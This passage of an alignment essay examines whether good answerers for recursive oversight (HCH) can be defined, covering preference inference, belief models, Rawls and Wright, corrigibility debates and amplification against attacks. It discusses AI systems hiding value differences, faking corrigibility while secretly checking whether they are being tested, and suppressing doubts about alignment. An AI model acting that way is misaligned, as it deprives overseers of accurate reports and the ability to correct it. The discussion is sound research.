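### Hard to infer is not the same as hard to define

Shimi's claim is about how hard it is to formalise good answerers, while the theorem is about what an observer can infer from behaviour. Calibration, for example, has an exact definition that does not mention anybody's values. Testing a pharmacist's calibration does require assuming that the pharmacist is trying to report honest probabilities, because one who wanted to seem hesitant could produce the same figures. But this assumes much less than a full account of what the pharmacist wants.

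The theorem shows that defining good reasoning and defining human values are connected problems, much like the equation x + y = 10, in which neither number is determined until the other is known. It does not show that every useful definition of good reasoning is as hard to write as a definition of human values.

Armstrong and Mindermann come closest to Shimi's claim when they remark that formalising a "reasonable" split between planner and reward would probably solve the whole problem, because an algorithm could then search for the best split. They mean a split that covers everything a person might do. Recursive oversight needs less than that on questions of fact. The hospital can mark an answer about average kidney function as wrong by checking the table, whatever the pharmacist cares about. It has no such check for the question of how many clots a bleed is worth, and there the theorem does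 support Shimi. (Whether writing the definition would itself take good judgement is a separate argument.)

### Beliefs have the same problem

Armstrong applied his result to Christiano's ascription universality, which requires a group of answerers to be better informed than any simple enough computation. Checking this means inferring what the computation believes from what it does. In a comment on *Towards formalizing universality*, Armstrong objected that this is impossible in general, just as it is for preferences. If a program outputs a 15% risk of bleeding for a patient, it may believe that figure and report it honestly, or it may believe the risk is 35% and aim to reassure. The observer has to specify the program's irrationality by hand, so Armstrong thought the process should be called "prescribing beliefs" rather than ascribing them.

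Christiano doesn't seem to have replied to Armstrong directly, but his definition already allows for part of the objection. He does not claim that a computation or a person has one true set of beliefs, so he requires the answerers to be better informed than the computation under every reasonable way of ascribing beliefs. He told another commenter that arbitrary extra beliefs would make no difference, because it is hard to be better informed than a computation only when the computation does work that makes its beliefs accurate. If someone credited a program with believing that every patient's risk is 50%, the pharmacists could easily be better informed than the program.

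This is a good answer for beliefs, although it still relies on the undefined word "reasonable". It doesn't work for values. A group can be better informed than two conflicting sets of beliefs at once, but it can't give an answer that is best under both R and −R.

### Adding assumptions about people

People judge one another's motives and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions that do not come from observation, and call these *normative assumptions*. They hope that a few of these, together with enough data, would be sufficient.

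Economists and computer scientists already work this way. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, review how both fields infer preferences from behaviour even though many reward functions fit it. A common assumption is that the probability of choosing an action depends on its value Q, relative to an amount of noise σ:

P(a) = exp(Q(a)/σ) / Σ exp(Q(a′)/σ),

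where the sum covers all the available actions. If the pharmacist answers "wait" three times in four, they value waiting more by σ ln 3, or about 1.1σ.

Economists usually explain this formula by supposing that the person always makes the best choice, but for reasons the observer can't fully see. Armstrong and Mindermann treat it as a model of someone who makes random mistakes. The pharmacist's occasional "adopt" is therefore a sound decision on the first account and an error on the second, and the formula fits equally well either way.

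Assumptions like these can be useful. Rawat and Rust report that Google Maps inferred travellers' preferences from 110 million trips and improved its route recommendations by 16–24%. Most travellers probably choose tolerable routes, and their mistakes may largely cancel out. A pharmacist who misreads the same kind of table every time is a harder case, because the formula treats a repeated mistake as a strong preference.

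Stronger assumptions about rationality don't always reveal more about a person's preferences. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers someone whose average loss from bad choices shrinks towards zero as they learn. In general, an observer can discover only which action this person prefers in each situation, because the person's behaviour need not show how they rank the others. Random mistakes of the kind in the formula are more informative, since people make serious mistakes less often than minor ones. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) cites earlier work in which explicitly modelling a person's irrationality led to better inferences than assuming they were rational. But the researcher must know in what way the person is irrational.

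Experiments can sometimes supply that knowledge. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) models a user who repeatedly chooses among options with unknown chances of success, while an observer sees only the choices. Suppose a pharmacist remembers half of all failures as successes. A treatment that works 40% of the time seems to work 70% of the time, so the pharmacist behaves exactly like an unbiased colleague whose treatment really works 70% of the time. Classifiers given only simulated choices did no better than chance at identifying which kind of user had made them.

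The observer can better detect confirmation bias, where the user overlooks failures of an option they already trust. If the observer makes that option fail repeatedly, an unbiased user abandons it and a biased one keeps choosing it. In simulations, 16 forced failures in a row were enough to separate the two types reliably. Biechy and colleagues say that this would be far too disruptive and that nobody should fabricate outcomes for real users. The test also assumes that the user wants to succeed. Someone who keeps choosing a failing treatment may simply like it. Even the observer in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, who knows how the person would respond to every possible experiment, couldn't rule this out.

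Examining the person's reasoning would provide another kind of evidence. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice has a very strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his confidence that he holds the one hand that beats hers. These exactly opposite rewards produce the same call, but inspecting Alice's algorithm would show whether she was calculating from the cards or from Bob's manner. This works only if the parts of the algorithm are labelled correctly. A brain has no labels, and a trained model standing in for the pharmacist would be easier to inspect but wouldn't have reliable labels either.

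### Modelling what the evaluator believes

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) adds the more specific assumption that people who evaluate an AI system score what they believe it did, which may differ from what it actually did. A developer who knew those beliefs could match each score to the behaviour the evaluator had in mind.

Their model represents a behaviour x by a list of features. Let f(x) be the real strengths of the features, b(x) the strengths the evaluator believes in, and r the values the evaluator attaches to them. Then

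score(x) = r · b(x) and worth(x) = r · f(x),

where the dot means multiplying each feature by its value and adding up. Suppose an AI system proposes three dosing plans, and the pharmacist counts each prevented clot as 1 and each serious bleed as −3. Plan A causes two bleeds that the pharmacist fails to notice.

| Plan | Clots prevented | Real bleeds | Believed bleeds | Score | Worth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
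| A | 10 | 2 | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| B | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| C | 8 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

A system that treated the scores as correct would choose plan A, the worst of the three. A system given the pharmacist's beliefs could learn the pharmacist's values correctly, even from a wrong score. It could use plan B to work out that a prevented clot is worth 1, and then plan C to work out that a bleed is worth −3. It would then calculate that plan A is worth only 4 and choose plan B.

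The system could not have done this without plan C. The pharmacist believed that plans A and B caused no bleeds, so their scores don't show how bad a bleed is. In general, another set of values r′ fits the same scores if (r′ − r) · b(x) = 0 for every x. The worth of each behaviour remains ambiguous if some such r′ gives (r′ − r) · f(x) ≠ 0 for some x. Lang and Forré call a belief model *complete* if no such ambiguity remains among the values that the developer considers possible. A developer who already knew that a bleed was three times as bad as a clot would not need plan C, but would have to get that ratio from another source.

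A complete belief model is enough for the developer if it *covers* the evaluator's true one, even if the two don't match exactly. Covering means that, for any values the evaluator might have, the developer's model can reproduce both the scores and the real worth of every behaviour. For example, a developer could record stomach bleeds and brain bleeds separately even if the pharmacist lumps them together. The extra detail does no harm as long as the scores still determine the value of each feature.

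A wrong belief model can fail without warning. Suppose the developer thinks the pharmacist believed that plan C caused three bleeds, when the pharmacist believed it caused one. The developer would then infer from the score of 5 that a bleed is worth −1. This model fits all three scores perfectly, values plan A at 8, and recommends it. Lang and Forré's guarantee applies only when the developer's model is correct or covers the correct one, and they leave approximately correct models to future work.

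Their theory also assumes that all errors come from false beliefs about the AI system's behaviour. A pharmacist who understands all three plans but miscalculates how bad a bleed is will therefore seem to have different values. The pharmacist whose answer changes with the wording could fit the theory if each summary leads them to believe something different about the trial. But the developer would have to find out what those beliefs are, and could not do so from the answers "adopt" and "wait".

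## Whether defining a good answerer already requires good judgement

Somebody could write a definition of a good answerer instead of deriving one from watching people. In *Epistemology of HCH*, Shimi claims that formalising "cooperative", "intelligent" and "reasonable" is arguably "just as hard as formalizing good judgment or human values", and so incredibly hard. He doesn't follow this claim with an argument.

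Good judgement differs from human values, since a swindler may weigh evidence very well and a kind person badly. "Just as hard" also combines two claims, that defining good answerers is no easier than the task it is compared with and that it is no harder. The first claim matters more for recursive oversight because, if it is true, nobody can make the method's assumptions about people precise without solving a problem that the method was supposed to help with. At least three arguments support this claim, though Shimi makes none of them.

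### "Reasonable" as a term of praise

Calling somebody reasonable is partly a compliment, because it implies that they think as they should. This suggests an argument from circularity:

1. A definition of "reasonable" either uses other evaluative words, such as "sensible" or "properly", or lists traits that a tester can check without evaluating the person's conclusions.
2. A definition that uses evaluative words is not exact until somebody defines good judgement.
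3. If the definition lists traits, a person could have them all and still judge badly.
4. A safety argument needs answerers who do not judge badly.
5. Therefore, only a definition of good judgement will do.

The philosopher Crispin Wright ran into a similar difficulty when he wrote about colour. He wanted to know when people's best judgements make it true that a thing has some quality, and when they merely detect it. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities* explains, his test starts from a statement of this form:

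If conditions C hold, then x is F if and only if S judges that x is F.

For "red", C might require outdoor light at noon on a cloudy summer's day and an attentive observer with normal eyesight. Anyone can check these conditions without knowing the object's colour. Wright forbids conditions that amount to "whatever it takes" for S to be right, because they make the statement trivially true. He also forbids conditions that assume facts about which things are F.

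A definition of a good answerer can easily break the first rule. Let F be "a better dosing rule", and let C require S to be reasonable. If a reasonable pharmacist is one who overlooks nothing important and gives everything its proper weight, then a reasonable pharmacist will pick the better rule. This is true by definition, so it doesn't help the hospital decide whom to hire.

In 1988 Wright tried to describe a good moral judge in this way. His example was judging whether Jones had made a "culpably insensitive" remark. The judge had to examine Jones's motives and the remark's foreseeable consequences, make no mistakes of fact or logic, and pay full attention. But the judge also had to be "morally-suitable", with the right principles or sentiments, and this requirement broke both of Wright's rules. He concluded that whether someone meets some of these conditions "is, irreducibly, a moral question".

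Wright's result supports the circularity argument on questions about values. HCH treats the answerer's considered judgement as the standard for how many clots a bleed is worth. If the definition of a good answerer already assumed the right number, consulting the answerer would add nothing. The support is much weaker on questions of fact, such as whether the two groups had similar kidney function, because the answerer only has to read the table. A hospital can choose answerers for these questions without circularity by checking their work on old tables.

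Wright found a partial way round his ban when he considered intentions. People usually know what they intend unless they are deceiving themselves, but "not deceiving themselves" covers an open-ended list of possible errors, so his ban excludes this condition. He proposed presuming that people are not deceiving themselves until their behaviour suggests otherwise. A hospital could similarly presume that its answerers are reasonable. But the presumption is safe only if other people would notice evidence against it, as they do when someone who says they intend to go shopping never leaves the sofa. An answerer who gives bleeds the wrong weight may leave no such evidence.

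### A judge defined by traits

John Rawls provided the best counterexample to the circularity argument. In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), he proposed studying the decisions of competent moral judges to find reasonable principles for settling conflicts between people's interests. He wanted to use those decisions as evidence for the principles, so he could not define a competent judge as someone who accepts the right principles. He defined one by a list of traits instead. The table applies these traits to the coherent fanatic, the pharmacist who dismisses any trial favouring the new dosing rule as fraudulent.

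| Trait | Rawls's requirement | The coherent fanatic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intelligence | Normal ability, of the kind that intelligence tests measure | Passes |
| Knowledge | What an average intelligent person knows about the world, and the facts of the case | Passes |
| Respect for evidence | Willing to use inductive logic to decide what to believe | Passes, if Bayes' rule with any starting beliefs is enough |
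| Weighing reasons | Looks for reasons for and against each option | Could pass by listing the new rule's advantages and then dismissing them |
| Open mind | Always willing to reconsider in the light of new evidence and reasons | Fails, since no trial could change their mind |
| Self-knowledge | Tries to know their own leanings and allow for them | Probably fails, since they never ask why every familiar rule seems certain |
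| Sympathy | Imagines each interest at stake as if it were their own | Could pass, since they may care deeply about patients |

Rawls's list excludes the fanatic, who satisfies the rules of probability, but only if the tester reads "willing to reconsider" strictly. The fanatic reads each new trial and thinks again, but always decides that the trial was a fraud. A tester could address this by asking beforehand which results would change the pharmacist's mind. A pharmacist who answers "none" fails, and the tester can see this without knowing which rule is safer.

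Rawls also warns against choosing judges by race, class or group membership, because these characteristics have no known connection with gaining knowledge. He considers choosing judges this way a mark of ideology. A hospital that recruited only pharmacists who belonged to a society for the defence of the old rule would be making this mistake, even if some of the recruits were excellent.

The sympathy requirement is harder to separate from values. Rawls needs it to exclude people like a pharmacist who is intelligent, well informed and open to evidence but cares only about patients under sixty. Yet weighing everyone's interests as carefully as one's own is already a demanding moral position. Rawls replies that such habits make fair decisions more likely without determining the content of moral insight. A critic could use Wright's second rule to answer that fairness is one of the things the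 judges were supposed to help us understand.

Rawls admits that his tests are vague and that some people would be hard to classify. The traits only make it reasonable to expect that somebody may come to know something, so a person with all of them can still be wrong. To make mistakes less likely, he restricts which decisions count. The judge must have nothing to gain or fear from the decision, must have looked into the facts and heard all sides, and must feel certain. The decision must not come from consciously applying an ethical theory, because Rawls wants to test such theories against it. The case must be a real conflict of interests, preferably an ordinary and fairly easy one, and competent judges must generally agree about similar cases. If a third of them decide one way, a third the other way and the rest do not know, Rawls discards all their decisions.

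Rawls calls what remains "considered judgments". Christiano's considered judgement is almost the opposite, since it is what somebody would conclude about a hard question after a great deal of help. Recursive oversight could connect the two ideas if splitting a hard question eventually produced ordinary cases that Rawls's judges could decide. But splitting also hides the context. The answerer with the table of patients has not heard all sides and does not know that a hospital is waiting. This does little harm if they only have to compare averages. But if they must judge whether the gap in kidney function is small enough to ignore, they may be deciding about patients' safety without the facts that Rawls requires.

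Rawls shows that somebody can define a good judge by listing traits, without mentioning good verdicts. As we would expect from the third premise of the circularity argument, this definition doesn't guarantee that the judge's verdicts will be good. To use it as a premise in a proof, a theorist would have to add a claim about how often people with these traits are right, and would need evidence for that claim. Someone hiring pharmacists could use the list as it is. Rawls needed good judgement to choose the traits, but exercising good judgement is much easier than formalising it. Examiners, for example, have long licensed pharmacists without a formal theory of judgement.

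Shimi quotes a proposal by Vanessa Kosoy that would help with writing such definitions. Kosoy suggests that philosophers should prefer simple theories that fit people's intuitions where intuition seems reliable, and then try those theories on new cases. By this method, a definition that accepted an ordinary careful pharmacist and rejected the coherent fanatic would have passed its first two tests.

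### Asking HCH what people value

Computer scientists often show that one problem is at least as hard as another by means of a *reduction*, a way of turning any solution to the first problem into a solution to the second. A reduction could connect good answerers with human values:

1. Suppose somebody has defined a good answerer exactly.
2. It is easy to define HCH exactly once there is an answerer to put in it.
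3. HCH works, meaning that with good answerers it gives the right answer to any question, including "What do people value?"
4. The two definitions together then define human values.
5. Therefore, defining a good answerer is at least as hard as defining human values, apart from the small effort of defining HCH.

If d(X) is the difficulty of defining X, the conclusion is

d(human values) ≤ d(good answerer) + d(HCH).

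The resulting definition would specify human values indirectly, and nobody could tell from it what those values are. Similarly, "the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π" specifies exactly one digit without revealing which. Christiano's claim that HCH is easy to specify relies on the same kind of definition.

The third premise is the weak one. Even if every copy of the pharmacist is honest and able, the group can miss a fact that no subquestion covers, or lose a skill that works only on a whole problem. "What do people value?" is also an especially risky question because it may keep leading to other questions about values, and a wrong answer can then support itself, whereas the dosing question ends in a table that somebody can read.

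Supporters of HCH often treat it as a substitute for one person thinking for a very long time. John Wentworth objected that it is more like an infinite bureaucracy whose members each think briefly. Rohin Shah replied that the comparison to one person was mostly an aid to intuition, and that the safety argument needs something like the claim that a large team of non-experts could be as capable as an expert. This claim is far weaker than the third premise, because a team could match the best expert on blood thinners and still be wrong about what people value. So supporters can think HCH is useful without accepting the reduction.

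The reduction compares two difficulties without showing that either is large, so people can accept it without being discouraged. If HCH worked and a list like Rawls's were enough to define its answerers, human values would have a short, indirect definition, and Shimi's "incredibly hard" would be the wrong description of both problems. The reduction also requires answerers who are good at every kind of question. Buhl and colleagues exclude value judgements from their safety case, so they need only answerers who are good at questions about AI research. An HCH built from those people wouldn't define human values.

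There may also be no single set of values for HCH to find. Christiano has written that a person does not have values in a very precise sense until combined with some process of deliberation. He expects he would reach somewhat different values by writing than by talking to himself, though he thinks such differences would shrink as he deliberated longer.

A similar problem arises in Wright's theory of colour. A red chameleon sits on a green carpet in the dark, and turns green when somebody switches on the light to judge its colour. Wright solves this by making claims only about the chameleon's colour once the light is on. Similarly, defining values through HCH picks out what the pharmacist would value after consulting many copies of themselves, which may differ from what the pharmacist values now.

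For the two problems to be equally hard, a definition of human values would also have to define good answerers. It would help with questions about values. If it implied that one bleed is as bad as three clots, a tester could mark an answerer who used another ratio as wrong. But it would not help anyone decide whether healthier kidneys could explain the trial's result. Defining a good answerer as someone whose answers lead to the best outcomes would be another "whatever it takes" condition. A usable definition has to describe how somebody with one table and one hour should reason, which a list of what people value doesn't do. In this respect, good answerers may be harder to define than human values. Shimi's comparison with good judgement is safer, because being reasonable mostly means having good judgement.

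Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which Shimi compares with HCH, handles these difficulties differently. CEV is what people would want if, among other things, they knew themselves well enough to catch their biases. That is close to a "whatever it takes" condition, and it makes some of CEV's good properties true by definition. HCH has no such condition, and its procedure is the same whether the human is a wise pharmacist or a four-year-old. Shimi points out that people therefore have to argue that HCH has the properties they want, whereas the definition of CEV can include them. Assuming that the humans in HCH are cooperative, intelligent and reasonable brings back much of what CEV's definition includes.

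### False philosophy that nobody notices

Wei Dai offers an argument that does not require HCH to work. It begins with his claim that an AI system is not safe if it leads the person in charge of it to false philosophical conclusions, especially about their own values. It makes no difference whether the system does this itself or lets through another system's messages. Applied to answerers, the argument runs as follows:

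1. An answerer who has reached false philosophical conclusions about what matters is not safe to rely on, however kind and clever they are.
2. A complete definition of a good answerer must therefore separate good philosophical reasoning from bad.
3. Separating them takes a theory of what makes philosophical reasoning good.
4. Nobody has such a theory.

Suppose a series of plausible messages persuades the pharmacist that a fatal bleed in a ninety-year-old hardly matters because the patient had little time left. The pharmacist may have overcome a sentimental prejudice or may have stopped recognising something important. Either change will probably make the pharmacist feel wiser, and no experiment would settle which one occurred.

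Dai thinks that people know almost nothing about how philosophy works, except that some human brains do it and sometimes seem to make progress. He observes that people's views tend to diverge when they cannot check their ideas by experiment or proof, as in politics and religion. Many decades after the theory of rational choice was first proposed, even experts were still confused about how it applies to bargaining. Dai expects that understanding philosophical reasoning well enough to carry out something like CEV would take decades after somebody found a promising approach, and he did not think anyone had found one.

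Dai asked Christiano how he could show that a system would not lead its user to false conclusions, or whether he meant to assume it was safe until somebody showed otherwise. Christiano replied that he was promising only a "benign" system, meaning one that is not actively optimising for something bad. He wrote that a window is benign in this sense, although it won't protect anybody from a sight that drives them crazy. Deliberation can go wrong with or without AI, and a benign system would try to deliberate in the way the user prefers. If the user would rather think about philosophy later, the system would try to keep that option open.

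The two men also discussed a thought experiment by the researcher Jessica Taylor. In it, an AI system puts some people in a secure box with food and housing, gathers as much power as it can, and asks them after a hundred years what to do next. They can settle some questions and postpone the rest for another hundred years. Dai thought that 10,000 of the sanest and most philosophically able people on Earth might give a reasonable answer. They would have to be able to solve every important philosophical problem eventually, and to leave enormous power unused until they knew how to use it safely.

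Christiano set the standard much lower. He thought one person thinking for a day would be enough, and ten people thinking for ten days would be better. They only had to make some progress towards becoming smarter while preserving their values. The AI system would have to understand what it means to keep the box secure and give the people inside control of the resources, but it would not have to solve philosophical problems itself. Dai worried that an attacker could find a loophole in any definition of "secure", and Christiano answered that the system could work without a formal definition.

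Christiano's lower standard is easier to meet, but it still contains an evaluative word, "progress". People in the box who grew steadily surer of a false view would probably call that progress too.

Dai doubted that every philosophical problem could wait, citing bargaining between AI systems as one example. Christiano had suggested that two equally powerful parties, A and B, could create a joint agent to gather resources and later toss a coin to decide who controls them. Suppose A's benefit is proportional to its share of the resources, r, while B's benefit is log r. A is indifferent between a guaranteed half and a coin toss for everything. For B, a guaranteed half is worth log ½, or about −0.7, but the coin toss carries a 50% chance of log 0, which is minus infinity. Christiano replied that B has no guaranteed half, because A can keep making risky bets until it either loses everything or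 can win a war. An honest, clever answerer might approve the coin toss because it looked fair, without considering B's attitude to risk.

Of the three arguments, Dai's supports Shimi the most. Dai makes a strong case that nobody can yet completely define a good answerer for questions about values. Christiano compares urgent philosophical problems to destructive technologies, which he considers a separate danger that deserves its own work. So he can grant that good judgement is hard to define and still deny that recursive oversight needs the definition.

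### Asking only for help and a willingness to be corrected

Christiano describes a weaker requirement in *Corrigibility* (2017). A corrigible AI system helps people find out whether they built the right system, correct any mistakes, stay informed, clarify what they want and remain in effective control. He argues that corrigibility is easier to secure than correct values because an almost corrigible system tends to become more corrigible.

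Suppose a hospital thinks a serious bleed is as bad as three clots, but its AI assistant has learned a ratio of two. An assistant that pursued its own values would have a reason to hide the difference and to pass on the wrong ratio to any system it helped to build. Christiano raises this problem for systems that are helpful only because they share a person's long-term values. In his view, a slight difference in values makes the system and the person adversaries, and he thinks this can happen in CIRL, the team game between a person and a robot. The payoff definition of a cooperative answerer has the same weakness.

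A corrigible assistant would treat its ratio of two as an estimate of what the hospital wants. It would know that the hospital would prefer a better estimate, so it would ask, accept the correction and build successors whose ratios were closer to three. It could do this without understanding people well. Christiano thinks that even a rough model of a person is enough to predict that they do not want anyone to lie to them or disable the off switch. He also thinks that recognising a plan as misleading is much easier than inventing one, and that these predictions should improve as systems become more capable.

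A simple model shows what is at stake. Let e be the distance between what the assistant is trying to do and what the hospital wants, and suppose each new version of the assistant multiplies it by k:

eₜ₊₁ = k × eₜ.

If k is 0.8, about a tenth of the original error is left after ten versions. If k is 1.1, the error grows to 2.6 times its original size. Christiano argues that k is below 1 for any system that starts close enough, within what he calls a "broad basin of attraction". He acknowledges that some small changes could still push a system out of the basin, and that developers have to design systems in which such changes are unlikely.

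In *Corrigibility*, Christiano suggests that a formal definition may only have to be roughly right. If he is right, the definition of a good answerer can be approximate. A corrigible answerer would not need the right ratio for weighing bleeds against clots. They could report that the recommendation depends on the ratio and let the hospital decide.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who proposed CEV and introduced the idea of corrigibility to AI research, partly agrees. He thinks corrigibility probably has a core that is simpler than human values as a whole. But he expects this core to be very hard to teach with human-labelled examples, because he considers deference an "anti-natural" shape for thought. He thinks almost any detailed way of thinking effectively leads a system away from deferring to others. A system might also seem corrigible while it was less intelligent than people, then reconsider the principle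 once it was more intelligent and behave in extreme ways. Yudkowsky would therefore not rely on corrigibility unless the principle was simple enough for people to formalise and check.

Christiano replied that he did not expect a system to hold corrigibility as a separate principle that it could reinterpret. He hoped that human supervision of individual reasoning steps would build corrigibility into the way the system thinks. Yudkowsky objected that anyone who could inspect single steps for properties that add up to intelligence and corrigibility would already have solved the alignment problem, and could use that knowledge to build an aligned, corrigible system directly. Christiano agreed with the first point but not the second, because people might be able to recognise safe steps without knowing which ones were effective, and a system built directly from that knowledge could be very inefficient.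 He conceded that corrigibility learned this way can fail on unfamiliar inputs. He put the odds at about 50–50 that there is a clean concept of corrigibility that people can state in advance and that matters for analysing AI systems.

Another participant in these discussions suspected that the broad basin contains systems that only seem corrigible. Such a system might spend 99% of its thinking on being helpful and a hidden 1% on working out whether anyone was testing it. Its overseers would think the error was shrinking with each version when it was not.

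Yudkowsky's objection applies more to trained models than to people. Many pharmacists are good at their jobs and also accept correction from the hospital, so competence and deference can coexist at the human level. But a model trained to stand in for the pharmacist may not learn both, and if it becomes much more capable than the pharmacist, experience with people provides little reassurance.

Corrigibility also cannot replace the other properties of a good answerer. A pharmacist who misreads a table will gladly accept a correction, but somebody has to notice the mistake first, and the pharmacist's copies in HCH will all make the same one. The definition also needs an account of what it is to mislead someone. Christiano is probably right that lies and disabled off switches are easy to recognise, but the two true summaries of the trial's patients, one reassuring and one alarming, are much harder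 to classify. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that the pharmacist's behaviour alone will not reveal which one was misleading.

Dai has since suggested, in *A Conflict Between AI Alignment and Philosophical Competence* (2025), that an AI system trained to be aligned may learn to suppress any reasoning that casts doubt on its values, or may realise that it should be less certain that it ought to align with humans and hide this belief. Dai sees a similar conflict between corrigibility and competence in philosophy and strategy. Among answerers, this conflict would arise whenever someone understood a problem better than the person correcting them. If the pharmacist found a real flaw in how the hospital compares bleeds with clots, a corrigible pharmacist would explain the flaw and then accept the hospital's decision, even if the hospital had not understood the explanation.

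The researcher Max Harms thinks Christiano is wrong to expect corrigibility to emerge from training a system to satisfy people's immediate preferences. Harms proposes making corrigibility the system's only goal, so that no other goal gives it a reason to resist correction. But Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Harms, reports that essentially no experiments have followed, and that nobody has produced a benchmark or training run to test the idea. So nobody knows whether k is below 1 for a system trained this way, or how close to corrigible it would have to start.

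## Limiting what each answerer sees and pooling their answers

A corrigible answerer has to accept correction on any question. Christiano has also proposed a remedy that requires good behaviour only on a set of simple questions small enough for people to check in advance. The group builds everything else from these questions. Pooling several answers reduces random mistakes, and Christiano hopes that limiting what each person sees will protect them from attacks, which are messages that make an answerer stop cooperating.

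### Voting against bad luck

Suppose a pharmacist answers yes-or-no questions and gets 1% of them wrong because of tiredness or a slip of the pen. If five pharmacists answer separately and vote, the majority is wrong only when at least three of them slip on the same question. The probability of that is

10 × 0.01³ × 0.99² + 5 × 0.01⁴ × 0.99 + 0.01⁵ ≈ 0.00001,

or about once in 100,000 questions.

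Recursive oversight needs something like this because splitting a question creates more chances for a mistake. Suppose that any wrong answer in the tree of 111 copies that worked on the dosing rule makes the recommendation wrong. If each copy is wrong 1% of the time, the recommendation is wrong 67% of the time. Replacing each copy with five voters reduces this to about 0.1%.

These figures depend on the slips being independent. Suppose instead that the pharmacist misreads any table that lists the control group second, and that 1% of tables do so. All five copies then misread the same tables, and the majority is wrong 1% of the time, as often as one pharmacist. Voting can even make a wrong answer more likely. If five independent answerers each have a 60% chance of getting a hard question wrong, the majority has a 68% chance of getting it wrong.

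Christiano calls the general problem *reliability amplification*, and he is more concerned with rare failures of cooperation than with careless errors. For example, he might feel an irresistible urge to watch the world burn on one day in a million, while a group of his copies might feel it on only one day in a billion.

Most questions in recursive oversight have more than two possible answers, so he suggests a different kind of vote. Three answerers discuss the question and each makes a proposal. Each then approves as many proposals as they like, and the group picks at random among those tied for the most approvals. If each answerer has a 1% chance of being a saboteur, two or more will be saboteurs only about three times in 10,000, so the vote mainly has to deal with a single saboteur. Picking a proposal at random would bring the failure rate back to 1%, so the vote helps only if honest answerers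 can recognise good proposals better than chance.

The answerers may not be able to agree on a good answer. Christiano imagines a question with 99 good answers and one bad one, where each answerer picks from the 100 at random. If the people with good answers can't agree on which to support, no vote will get the failure rate below 1%. Long projects are harder still, because each answerer may have a plan that only they could carry out, so choosing a plan means relying on one person. To avoid this, the answerers would first have to write down a shared plan that any of them could finish. Criticising one another also leaves them less time to think about the question. And a saboteur who is much cleverer than the others can propose something whose faults they won't foresee.

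Even when voting works, the failure rate has to start low. Suppose that splitting a question multiplies the failure rate by ten, and that a vote among three answerers then turns a rate of p into about 3p². Together, the two steps lower the failure rate only if it starts below about one in 300. A rate of 0.1% rises to 1% and then falls to 0.03%, so the developer can repeat both steps and gain each time. A rate of 1% rises to 10% and then falls only to 3%, and it gets worse with every repetition.

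### Why a sub-question can be simpler than the question

Voting does not protect against an attack that works on every voter. Christiano writes that if a clever argument could convince him to sabotage the group, showing it to ten copies of him would convince all ten. He uses *security amplification* to mean combining answerers into a group that is harder to attack than any of its members.

His hope depends on ranking questions by complexity. If the group splits every question above some base level into simpler ones, and the simplest attack on a person is above that level, then any question complex enough to contain an attack will reach people only in pieces too simple to contain one. The simplest attack on the group must therefore be more complex than the simplest attack on a person. Such a group can then replace each person in a larger group, and so on, until nobody could find an attack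 in practice.

To define complexity, Christiano imagines someone who picks questions at random by any method that isn't malicious, such as typing random letters or thinking of something that happened to them last week. Half the time, this person picks a question, works out how an answerer would split it, and takes one of the pieces at random. If μ(Q) is the probability that the whole process produces the question Q, the complexity of Q is

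k(Q) = −log₂ μ(Q).

A question that comes up once in 1,024 draws has a complexity of 10 bits, and each extra bit makes a question half as likely.

Now suppose that answerers split every question into N sub-questions, and that Q₁, Q₂ and so on are all the questions that lead to the sub-question Q′. One way to draw Q′ is to draw any of these and then take the right piece, so

μ(Q′) ≥ Σ μ(Qᵢ) / 2N.

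The 2 is there because the person uses this method half the time. Somebody who sees only Q′ can guess that it came from the original question Q with probability μ(Q)/Σ μ(Qᵢ). If we write this probability as 2⁻ᵇ, then b is the number of bits of information about Q that the sub-question discards. Substituting and taking logarithms gives

k(Q′) ≤ k(Q) + log₂ 2N − b.

With 16 sub-questions, log₂ 2N is log₂ 32, or 5, so a sub-question that discards 5 bits is no more complex than the original, and one that discards more is simpler. For a sub-question to be simpler, somebody who sees it must have less than a 1-in-32 chance of guessing where it came from.

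The answerer who compared two columns of kidney results did not know that a hospital was waiting. If the same two columns could have come from any of 1,024 equally likely questions about drugs, diets or kidney diseases, this sub-question discards 10 bits and is at least 5 bits simpler than its parent. Suppose every split makes questions at least 5 bits simpler, and the original question has a complexity of 100 bits. After 15 levels, each question has a complexity of at most 25 bits. Splitting each question sixteen ways produces about 10¹⁸ questions at that level, but nearly all of them must be repeats. Each different question has a probability of at least 1 in 34 million, and probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so there are at most 34 million different questions that simple.

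The calculation fails if a sub-question reveals its origin. Suppose a drug company's letter contains a cunning passage, and an answerer copies it into a sub-question that asks whether the passage is true. Anyone who sees the passage can tell which letter it came from, so b is close to zero and the formula allows the sub-question to be 5 bits more complex than the original. Christiano is sure that his definition of complexity isn't right, but expects that somebody can find a better one.

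### A letter that nobody reads

Someone also has to split the letter, and a person who read all of it to do so would already have read any attack in it. Christiano proposes *meta-execution*, in which people handle text through pointers, like those in strong HCH. The first answerer sees only a short line, such as "What should the hospital do about the letter in the red box?", and can't see inside the box. They can open it to reveal one more small piece, pass a question about it to another answerer, or reply. One answerer learns that the letter has twenty paragraphs, another learns that the sixth is about a trial, and a third looks at a single word. Each must reply within a fixed number of steps.

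Christiano tests the idea on an imaginary person who fails whenever they come across the phrase "not playing solitaire". In meta-execution, one answerer might see that a sentence denies something about somebody, while another sees that the thing denied is an activity, so nobody has to see the whole phrase. Answerers could still come up with the phrase themselves, so he suggests that they vary their wording at random, which would make it hard for an attacker to force any particular phrase on them.

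A misleading argument is harder to break into parts. An answerer could ask whether the conclusion in the red box follows from the premises in the blue and green boxes without reading any of them. But there might be an argument that persuades whoever reads it, and an outline of its steps might persuade the next person too, and so on at every level. Meta-execution would not stop such an argument. Christiano found it hard to think of a plausible example that was plainly wrong, and he wasn't sure that an argument that survived so much checking should count as an attack.

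### How simple a question has to be

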